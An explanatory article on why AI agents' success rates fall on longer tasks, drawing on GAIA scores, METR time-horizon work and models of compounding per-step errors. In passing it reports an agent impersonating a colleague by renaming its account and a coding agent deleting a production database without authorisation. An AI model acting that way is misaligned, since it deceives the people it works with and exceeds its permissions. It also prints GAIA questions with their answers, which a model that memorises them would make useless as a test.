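# Agent success rates and task length: what GAIA, the time-horizon studies and step-level experiments show

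## Steps, trajectories and how agents are scored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Agents look up facts, repair software and analyse data, and they succeed less often on longer tasks. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 with plugins answered 30% of the easiest questions in *GAIA*, a set of 466 test questions for AI assistants, and none of the hardest, which tend to need the most steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and found that success fell as that time rose. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were tested in *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use clinical tools, and there too answers become less accurate as the reference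 solution gets longer.

The fall in agents' success rates on longer tasks is well established, but its cause is less clear because different failures within a run could produce it. Telling these failures apart depends on how we define a step, length and success.

### One question, two attempts

Mialon and colleagues print one GAIA question together with a person's full solution. The question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, from January to May 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The correct answer is 90. The annotator, the person who wrote and solved the question, needed a web browser, eight minutes and eight steps:

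1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Follow the top link to nih.gov.
3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
4. Open the "More" menu and pick "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the date fits January to May 2018.
7. Switch to the "Tabular View" of the record.
8. Scroll to "Actual Enrollment" and write down the number.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, gave the same question to two versions of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that they had trained differently. A language model only produces text, so to act it needs software that passes its requests to tools, returns the results and keeps the history. This software is called the scaffold, or harness. In Jin and colleagues' very simple scaffold, the model writes some reasoning at each turn and chooses to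 search the web, summarise the history so far or give its answer. The run lasts at most 25 turns. "Agent" here means the model and the scaffold together, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

One of the two agents searched four times, narrowing its query to the trial's registry number, and then answered 90. The other ran a search, wrote a garbled summary that copied out all the results, repeated the search and answered 100.

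Each of these turns is a step, which consists of one action by the agent and the response it gets. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines a step slightly more finely, as a thought, an action and an observation. A trajectory is the full record of the steps in one run. The two acne trajectories are short, with five and four steps. In the *Locating Hidden Failures* collection, runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and the longest reach 200.

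GAIA's scoring program compares only the agent's final answer with the correct one, allowing for small differences in format. If the correct answer is 90, an answer of 90 earns full credit and an answer of 100 earns none. This measures end-to-end success, which requires a correct final result and gives no credit for partial progress. Kwa and colleagues also count each task as either a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, they set a threshold at roughly human performance and count anything below it as failure.

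### Three measures of length

Eight is one estimate of the acne question's required steps, the number of steps needed to complete it. Researchers cannot determine this number from the task alone, so they usually count the steps in a person's solution, though Mialon and colleagues caution that an AI system might proceed differently. Someone who knew that the NIH keeps its trials at ClinicalTrials.gov could skip most of the first four steps. Solutions can also go out of date. The annotator used the classic version of that site, which closed in 2024, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *A Modern ClinicalTrials.gov Website* (2024). The count also depends on the chosen step size: the annotator counted single clicks, whereas one search in Jin and colleagues' scaffold can replace several of them.

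Additional steps count as making a task longer only if they depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

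The second measure is human time, which is eight minutes for the acne question. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This figure describes the task rather than the agent, which is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions. Human time also depends a good deal on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues report a software problem that took the code's maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81. In recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they also saw that between a quarter and three quarters of the time went on reading instructions or working out how to submit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that, on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of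 human time, and the time people spend on instructions and submission may be part of the reason.

Steps taken, the number of steps an agent used in a run, is the easiest of the three to record. For the acne question, it was five in one run and four in the other, compared with the annotator's eight. GAIA's easiest level, Level 1, is nominally for questions of no more than five steps, but it includes the acne question despite the annotator's count of eight, presumably because the question needs only one tool.

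The number of steps an agent takes is a flawed measure of task length because failure changes it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. This failure made the run long, because the agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

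On SWE-bench Verified, three coding agents studied in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) took on average between 22 and 74 more steps in failed runs than in successful ones. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an agent answering research questions with a DeepSeek model succeeded in 88.7% of runs that ended within 20 actions, but in only 6.9% of runs that took 61 to 100. Easy questions end early, while hard ones keep the agent working until it gives up or guesses, so these figures don't show that the agent gets worse after its sixtieth action.

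Comparing runs on a single task removes that difference in difficulty, but not the effect of the agent's habits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), one version of an agent solved a text-editor task in 5 of 8 attempts, with 13 steps per run. A version trained for longer horizons solved it in 3 of 8, with 23 steps per run. Eight attempts per version are too few to trust the gap. The failed runs on a neighbouring task are more informative. The agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either tried repeatedly to fix it without making progress or broke the script in the attempt.

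Failure can also shorten runs, as in the acne example, where the wrong run was the shorter one. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that GPT-4 most often repeated actions that had already failed (12 of 31 runs), while o1, a later model, most often gave up too early (16 of 32). Step limits distort the count further. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200, so many of the runs counted as failures at 100 steps were unfinished.

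A graph of success against steps taken mixes cause and effect. Required steps and human time are rough estimates, but researchers can fix them before the agent starts, so the agent's behavior can't affect them.

### Three explanations

If success does fall as required steps or human time rises, one explanation is that small risks add up. Each of the annotator's eight steps could go wrong, for example if a search turns up the wrong trial, a page fails to load, or someone reads the wrong row. No single step is hard, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Toby Ord applies this idea to METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

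A single hard step may also decide the outcome. In the acne question, that step is most likely the date check. A copy of the trial's registry record, *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, lists a study that ran from March 2017 to March 2018, which does not match the question's "January to May 2018". The May in the question may come from the record's last update, on 2 May 2018. A careful solver could reject the right trial because of this mismatch and look for another, even though the other seven steps are close to routine. If this explanation is right, agents fail long tasks more often because those tasks are more likely to contain at least one such step.

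Alternatively, longer tasks may be harder throughout. One of METR's shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of its eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trades runs 30 times faster. These tasks differ in far more than length. An agent that fails at the graphics code may lack a skill it needs from the start, and would do no better on a job half as long.

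All three explanations can produce the same falling curve. An agent might complete 90% of short tasks and about half of long ones for any of three reasons. Each long task may amount to seven short ones in a row, since 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48. Half of the long tasks, and a tenth of the short ones, may contain a step that the agent never gets right. Or the long tasks may require expertise that the agent has in only half of the subjects they cover. The remedy depends on the cause. Checking every step would help a lot if small risks add up, but hardly at all if the agent lacks the expertise.

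Several of these could hold at once, and a task can fail for different reasons in different runs.

### What the final answer hides

End-to-end scoring does not record where a run went wrong. In the acne run that gave the wrong answer, the first search found the right trial, but the agent later took 100 as the enrolment figure without checking the record. An agent that never found the trial would also have scored zero. In *Odysseys*, Claude Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing New York hotel rates for a birthday weekend, then looked up baseball games, and ran out of steps before writing the required trip summary.

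An agent's final answer sometimes comes from its scaffold rather than a model. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed runs on GAIA and similar questions. In 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter shut down the component in charge, and the scaffold then issued a final answer itself. Scoring only the final answer would count these crashes as ordinary mistakes.

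The obvious alternative is to grade each step against a reference solution, but Mialon and colleagues left this out of GAIA because different paths can lead to the correct answer and they saw no simple way to grade them. The results in *MedCTA* support their decision. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, matched the first step of the reference solution on about a third of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on none. The much larger model is unlikely to have taken a bad first step every time, and more likely to have taken a different path.

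Researchers have therefore turned to comparisons that hold some things fixed and let others vary:

- GAIA's difficulty levels allow a comparison with the agent and the scoring rule held fixed, while the questions differ in steps, tools and subject.
- METR's measurements also hold the agent and the pass-or-fail rule fixed, and order the tasks by human time, though the kind of work changes along with the length.
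- Statistical re-analyses keep METR's results as they are and change only the assumed relation between length and success.
- Repeated runs hold both the task and the agent fixed, so that chance accounts for most of what differs between attempts.
- Controlled experiments aim to keep every step equally hard and change only how many there are.
- Restarts from the middle of a failed run hold fixed everything the agent had done up to that point, and measure how often it can still succeed from there.

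## Why one failed step can fail the whole task

The idea that small risks add up has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a task has n required steps, and the agent succeeds only if it does all of them correctly. Let p₁ be the chance that it gets the first step right, p₂ the chance that it gets the second right once the first is right, and so on. The chance of end-to-end success, P, is the product of these per-step success rates:

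P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

No rate is above 1, so each extra factor lowers P or leaves it unchanged, and P can never exceed the lowest rate. The steps need not be independent, because each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about where autonomous systems need outside checks, uses this fact to show that if every rate is at least p, then P is at least pⁿ.

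If every rate equals p, then P = pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would answer GAIA's eight-step acne question correctly in 66% of attempts. Solving the formula for n gives the number of steps an agent can do with an overall success rate of s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), n is about 13 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Agents with rates of 0.99 and 0.999 are hard to tell apart on a single step, but they complete a 100-step task 37% and 90% of the time, respectively.

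Economists have multiplied success rates in the same way to study factories and firms. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made its O-ring seals malfunction. Kremer wanted to explain why small differences in skill could go with enormous differences in income between countries. If each worker preserves 99% of the product's value on average, 82% remains after 20 tasks, but if each preserves 95%, only 36% remains.

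Kremer's rates measure the share of a product's value that is kept, so a rate of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty or one whose products all sell at a 5% discount. End-to-end scoring is harsher than most markets because it gives no partial credit.

The order of the steps doesn't change the product, but a later mistake wastes more work. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands. A mistake in the face or hands would have spoiled everyone's work. An agent that goes wrong at step 190 of 200 scores zero, as does one that goes wrong at step 2, but the first has used far more computation.

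### How much the weakest step matters

Another paper on economic development, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, cites the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a chain of fallible steps, the weakest step sets only an upper limit on the success rate, because the other steps can fail too. A task with nine steps that each have a success rate of 0.99 and one with a rate of 0.60 has an overall success rate of 0.55. Raising the weak step to 0.90 lifts the total to 0.82, whereas making the other nine perfect lifts it only to 0.60.

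Ten steps at 0.94 give almost the same total, 0.54, without any dominant step.

Logarithms make the difference measurable because they turn the product into a sum: ln(P) = ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(pₙ). Each step's share of the loss is ln(pᵢ) divided by ln(P). The weak step at 0.60 accounts for 85% of the loss in its task, and each of the other nine steps accounts for less than 2%. When all ten steps are at 0.94, each accounts for 10%.

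The hard step's share of the loss depends on how many routine steps surround it. One step with a success rate of 0.60 lowers the task's success rate as much as 51 steps at 0.99. With 99 routine steps instead of nine, the task's success rate falls to 22% and the hard step's share of the loss falls to 34%, so the routine steps account for most of the loss. Perfecting the hard step would then raise the task's success rate to 37%, while perfecting the routine steps would raise it to 60%.

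Fixing a hard step also helps more when the other steps are reliable. In a ten-step task, raising one step's success rate by ten percentage points raises the task's success rate by about nine points if the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, but by only about four if they each succeed 90% of the time. Kremer makes the same point about hiring, where a skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers rarely make mistakes.

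### When the agent can repair an error

The reasoning so far treats every error as final, but agents can sometimes notice that a search returned the wrong page or that a program crashed, and try again. Suppose the agent makes an error at each step with probability e and immediately repairs a fraction r of its errors. The rate of unrepaired errors is then e(1 − r). With 20 steps and e = 0.05, the agent succeeds 36% of the time without recovery and 82% of the time with r = 0.8. The success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly, and the length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 13 steps to 69.

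An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. An agent that notices 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those has a recovery rate of 81%. If it notices only half, its recovery rate can't exceed 50%, however good it is at repair.

The formula also assumes that an agent never corrects an error it doesn't catch immediately. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) suggests a two-state model in which an agent that goes off track can return at any later step. If an agent on track slips with probability e at each step and an agent off track returns with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r). For e = 0.05 and r = 0.2, that is 80%, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. With the same values, the formula's error rate of e(1 − r) per step gives less than a 0.1% chance of still being on track after 200 steps.

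Which model is more accurate depends on whether the agent can repair its errors. It can usually fix a wrong line in a draft program. But Li and colleagues mention a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database without authorisation. Later steps in such a run may not be able to recover the data. If even a small share of errors is irreversible, the success rate again eventually falls towards zero as tasks get longer.

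Outside checks can repair some of the errors. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps at p = 0.95, which would succeed only 0.6% of the time without checks. They add a check after every 13 steps and assume that each check corrects whatever has gone wrong with probability 0.99. The chance that any of the eight checks fails is then at most 3.8%. In this model, a single check at the very end lowers the risk to 1.0%, because one check has fewer chances to fail than eight. But the model assumes that errors from 100 steps are as easy to correct as errors from 13. In practice, early checks catch errors before others build on them. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any irreversible action.

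### Other routes and second attempts

The product rule assumes that every step must succeed, but many steps have alternatives. Suppose an agent can find a fact through either a search engine or an official database, and each works 60% of the time, independently of the other. At least one will then work 84% of the time. In the task with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6, adding a second way to complete the weak step would raise overall success from 55% to 77%, provided the agent can tell when the first has failed.

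Kremer's model does not allow this substitution within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a second kind of job, where two mediocre workers provide the same labour as one excellent worker. Agents' tasks plausibly contain steps of both kinds. An agent can look up a date in several ways, but it has only one chance to send an email to the right person.

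Second attempts help most when a checker can judge each step separately. In the earlier example of 20 steps at 0.95, with a checker that never errs, a second try at the whole task raises success from 36% to 59%, while a second try at each failed step raises it to 95%, because the agent keeps the steps it has already completed correctly. Programming allows such checks when the parts of a program have good tests. An agent answering a research question often has no comparable way to check whether it has opened the right record.

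All these gains depend on a second attempt having a fresh chance of success. If an agent with a success rate of 0.60 gets the step right 60% of the time on any task, three tries with a reliable checker raise the rate to 94%. But if it always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, because it lacks some knowledge, three tries leave the rate at 60%. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer wins. They cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but explain that voting helps little with missing facts because every sample fails in the same way.

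### When errors come together

Correlation between errors within a run also matters. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact success rate for the task when each rate is measured only on runs where all earlier steps were correct. If the rates are measured across all runs, multiplying them is safe only if errors are independent. Suppose that each of 20 steps goes wrong in 5% of runs. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. If they all fall in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as for any single step. If no two errors fall in the same run, the agent never succeeds, because every run contains an error.

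Errors cluster when some tasks are harder than others. If the success rate per step is 0.99 in half the tasks and 0.91 in the other half, the average is 0.95, but 48% of 20-step tasks succeed, compared with 36% if every step had a 0.95 success rate. At 100 steps, 18% succeed instead of less than 1%, and nearly all of those successes come from the easier half. Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that such mixtures make the overall success rate decline more slowly than exponentially, even if the simple formula holds for each task.

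An error can also make later errors more likely, because a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) roughly models the error rate at step t as q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the error rate when there are no earlier mistakes and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate reaches 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. These values are illustrative, because the paper does not fit the formula to data.

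If a single error fails the task, this feedback does not affect end-to-end success, because the task has already failed by the time any later errors occur. Feedback matters when the agent could have recovered, because each further mistake makes recovery harder.

The same problem arises in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between the program's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps. In the version given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a program that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered,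 where the demonstrations offer no guidance.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the number of failed steps can grow with the square of the task's length. If each step has an error probability of ε, the first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). A learner that never recovers fails that step and every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all for a task of T steps. At ε = 0.01, it fails an average of 2.0 steps out of 20 and 7.2 out of 40, so doubling the length causes nearly four times as many failed steps. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

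These figures are counts of wasted steps. The chance of a run without any error is 82% for 20 steps and 67% for 40, whether or not the learner can recover from an error. Citing the quadratic result as evidence that agents' success rates must collapse on long tasks therefore confuses the number of wasted steps with the chance of an error-free run.

Ross and colleagues also showed that being able to recover from mistakes limits the extra cost. Suppose that ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to length as long as u stays small. To train such a learner, they proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the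 learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, which include its own mistakes and ways to recover from them. They tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves, however, that in the worst case even a learner that can question the expert does no better than one that simply copies.

### The argument against language models

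Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, used the product rule to argue against language models in general. Such models are autoregressive, meaning that they write an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. LeCun wrote on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In September 2025 he was still calling these models "doomed" at a seminar, PPC Land reported.

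The formula alone sets no particular limit on length. At e = 1%, a model has an even chance of producing 69 tokens, about a paragraph, without an error. To have the same chance over 10,000 tokens, it would need an error rate of about one in 14,000. The argument holds only if e cannot fall that low and the formula describes how models fail.

LeCun has conceded part of the second point. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the amount of truth in the training data might pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun answered that training can prepare a model for perhaps 80% of what people ask, but never for the long tail of unusual questions. He may be right, but his argument is about unfamiliar questions, which a model can get wrong as easily in a short answer as in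 a long one.

Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that they are unrecoverable. Theoretical work often makes the last assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which calls LeCun's point the "snowballing errors" criticism, states it for questions with a single correct response, where any wrong token is final. Miranda proposes comparing the two-state recovery model and (1 − e)ⁿ against the success rates of a language model paired with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean. The verifier rejects invalid steps so that the model can try again. The post reports no results from this test.

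In 2023, a commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* had already argued that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, detect the error and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replied that this doesn't address a different worry, that a model's own text drifts away from the human text it learned from. In that commenter's game against a chess program, GPT-4 played legal moves until about thirty moves in, then got the positions of the pieces wrong and suggested three illegal moves. One game with an old model is weak evidence, but it illustrates an error that the model could not detect.

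Arbuzov and colleagues attack the assumption of a constant rate. They argue that most tokens are nearly certain given the text around them, and that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, carry most of the risk. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much smaller rate on the others. How success falls with length then depends on how k grows. Suppose that a text of some length has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 2% and that the other tokens are safe, which gives a success rate of 67%. If a text four times as long has 40 key tokens, the rate falls to 45%. If it has 80, the rate falls to 20%, just as the plain exponential formula predicts.

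The argument therefore holds only if k grows more slowly than n, which Arbuzov and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. Their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, though slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. Their more lasting point, which also applies to agents, is that the number of consequential decisions may measure length better than the number of tokens or steps.

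### Errors that build up to a threshold

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by giving different weights to the earlier ones, a process called attention. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suppose that these weights are always slightly off. On a long input, the model gives a little weight to many irrelevant tokens, and the small errors add up. The model still picks the right token unless the sum of these errors crosses a threshold.

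They assume that the largest error in a run follows a normal distribution in each of a few "error directions", roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one. Its typical size grows in proportion to the task's length, L. The model has two adjustable numbers, the number of directions and a noise rate, ν. With two directions, the formula for accuracy is short:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(νL²))

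Comparing two imaginary models that each have a 50% chance of success at the same task length shows that the resulting curve differs from the product rule's.

| Task length, compared with the length at which success is 50% | Success with a constant error rate per step | Success in the threshold model with two error directions |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 94% |
| Same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% |
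| Ten times | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks, drops quickly, and then declines more slowly than an exponential would.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list, multiplying numbers and listing the moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually 200 for each length and model. The threshold formula fitted well in nearly every case, but they report that a formula assuming independent errors for each token did not. In several tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt spelled out the procedure, but accuracy still collapsed at long lengths. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps rather than working out what they were.

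The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on plain addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure, the formula fitted. They also reduced errors in multiplication by having the model label each digit with its place in the number. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

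Raju and Netrapalli inferred the noise in attention from the accuracy curves instead of measuring it inside the models, so a good fit does not prove the mechanism. The fits also don't show how strongly the small errors are correlated. The total error typically grows in proportion to length if the small errors are all in the same direction, and with the square root of length if they are unrelated. Both versions fitted equally well on average.

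Raju and Netrapalli's account explains why short tasks go so well. When the model picks a token, it discards any error too small to change the choice, so the next step starts from an exact digit instead of a slightly blurred one. Small errors are therefore corrected without having to be detected. Their account also means that a model's error rate can rise with length even if every step is equally easy, so a rising error rate doesn't by itself show that the later steps are harder. It is uncertain whether the same holds for agents, because Raju and Netrapalli tested single answers built from a small set of symbols, and an agent's history of web pages, error messages and program code is much more varied.

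## GAIA results by number of required steps

GAIA provides a first test of the product rule on real agents because its 466 questions fall into three levels that require progressively more steps. Mialon and colleagues released it in November 2023. They wanted questions that people find simple but tedious, with answers that are easy to check but can be reached only by carrying out a series of actions accurately.

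### How GAIA's authors wrote and checked the questions

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves and then paid annotators to write more. Except for self-contained puzzles, each question needed a source unlikely to disappear, such as a Wikipedia article or an attached file. Every answer had to be a number or a few words, and could not already appear on the web in plain text. For the harder levels, the instructions suggested combining several sources. Each writer also recorded the steps, tools and minutes their own solution took.

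Two other people then answered each question independently. If their answers differed from the writer's for any reason other than their own mistake, the team repaired the question or dropped it. Writing and checking each question took about two hours of work in total.

The levels depend on the number of steps and tools in the writer's solution:

- Level 1 questions generally need no more than 5 steps and at most one tool.
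- Level 2 questions need roughly 5 to 10 steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

These limits are loose. The eight-step acne question is at Level 1, and a question with fewer than ten steps can go into Level 3 if it involves complicated web navigation. The levels are therefore partly a judgement of difficulty, which would itself create some link between level and score.

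One Level 2 question comes with a photo of a pint of ice cream. It asks how far the ice cream's butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The solver has to read the label, find the standard and do a short calculation.

A Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one looking much smaller than the other. The solver must identify the smaller-looking one, find his NASA astronaut group, look up how long each member of that group spent in space, exclude those who never flew, and give the surname and minutes of the member with the least time. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes. A solver who misidentifies the astronaut may do every later step correctly but for the wrong group.

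The people who checked the questions took 6.8 minutes on average at Level 1, 10.5 at Level 2 and 17.7 at Level 3.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table compares people with agents from three periods. The 2023 figures come from Mialon and colleagues, and the 2025 figures come from Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark*, part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where "High" means the model had a larger reasoning budget. The last row is a June 2026 submission from the company CustomGPT.ai, which was the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard as of July 2026.

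| | Questions | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | Valid questions only | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4, 2023 | All 466 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins, 2023 | All 466 | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 High, 2025 | 165 public | 71.7 | 67.4 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High, 2025 | 165 public | 67.9 | 64.0 | 57.7 |
| CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22, June 2026 | 301 private | 97.85 | 91.82 | 87.76 |

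In 2023, success rates fell steeply as questions required more steps. AutoGPT, a scaffold that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, correctly answered about one of the 245 Level 2 questions. GPT-4 with plugins did better, but a person chose the plugins for each question, so Mialon and colleagues treated its score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with well-chosen tools.

Agents' Level 2 scores caught up with their Level 1 scores before their Level 3 scores did. In GAIA's *results public*, a file of official scores on the public questions, an agent called FRIDAY scored 45% at Level 1, 35% at Level 2 and 12% at Level 3 in January 2024. By December 2024, an agent from the company h2o.ai had reached 68%, 67% and 42%.

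By June 2026, the drop in agent scores between Level 1 and Level 3 had shrunk to nearly the human drop. CustomGPT.ai's agent lost 10 points, while people lost nearly 7. At Levels 2 and 3, the agent's scores were within half a point of the human scores.

*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness*, the company's 2026 blog post, reports a slightly higher Level 3 score than the leaderboard does: 44 correct answers out of 49, or 89.80%. The official Level 3 score of 87.76% corresponds to 43 correct answers, but the official average of 93.36% fits 44, so the leaderboard's figures are inconsistent by one question.

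### People and question writers

People also did worse on the longer questions, and the published scores probably understate by how much. Mialon and colleagues scored people only on valid questions, meaning those where at least one of the two people checking the question reached the writer's answer. Questions that both checkers got wrong therefore could not lower the human score. Since a valid question has at most one wrong answer out of two, the 12.7% error rate at Level 3 means that about a quarter of the valid questions had one wrong answer, compared with about an eighth at Level 1.

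Human error rates rise roughly in proportion to the time people spent. Dividing each level's error rate by its average time gives 0.9% per minute at Level 1, 0.8% at Level 2 and 0.7% at Level 3. A small, steady risk of error per minute would produce about this pattern, and Mialon and colleagues attribute the human errors to inadvertent mistakes.

Longer questions were also harder to write. Of 623 newly written questions, 75% of those at Level 1 were valid, compared with 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. A question that combines several sources can be ambiguous in more places, for example when a web page exists in two versions. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguities probably remained after the checks. Web pages have also changed since 2023. If the remaining flaws are also more common at Level 3, flawed questions cause some of the best agents' remaining failures there.

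### Checking the product rule

If every Level 1 question took 5 steps, every Level 2 question took 10, and all steps were equally likely to fail, an agent's Level 2 score should be the square of its Level 1 score. GPT-4 with plugins scored 30.3% at Level 1, which implies a per-step success rate of 79% and a Level 2 score of 9.2%. It actually scored 9.7%. For CustomGPT.ai's agent, the same calculation gives a per-step success rate of 99.6% and a Level 2 score of 96%. It actually scored 92%.

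The close match for 2023 owes a lot to the choice of 5 and 10. If the averages were 5 and 8 steps, the prediction would be 15%, and if they were 4 and 10, it would be 5%. The loose limits allow either. Most other agents fit less well even with 5 and 10:

| | Level 1 (%) | Level 2, predicted (%) | Level 2, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools, 2023 | 13.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4, 2023 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
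| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins, 2023 | 30.3 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| FRIDAY, January 2024 | 45.3 | 20.5 | 34.9 |
| h2o.ai's agent, December 2024 | 67.9 | 46.1 | 67.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 High, 2025 | 71.7 | 51.4 | 67.4 |
| People, 2023 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| CustomGPT.ai's agent, June 2026 | 97.85 | 95.7 | 91.8 |

The rule predicts too low a Level 2 score for 22 of the 23 results in Princeton's table and is almost exactly right for the other, o4-mini Low. The 23 results are not independent evidence because all the agents answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set of Level 1 questions would affect every result.

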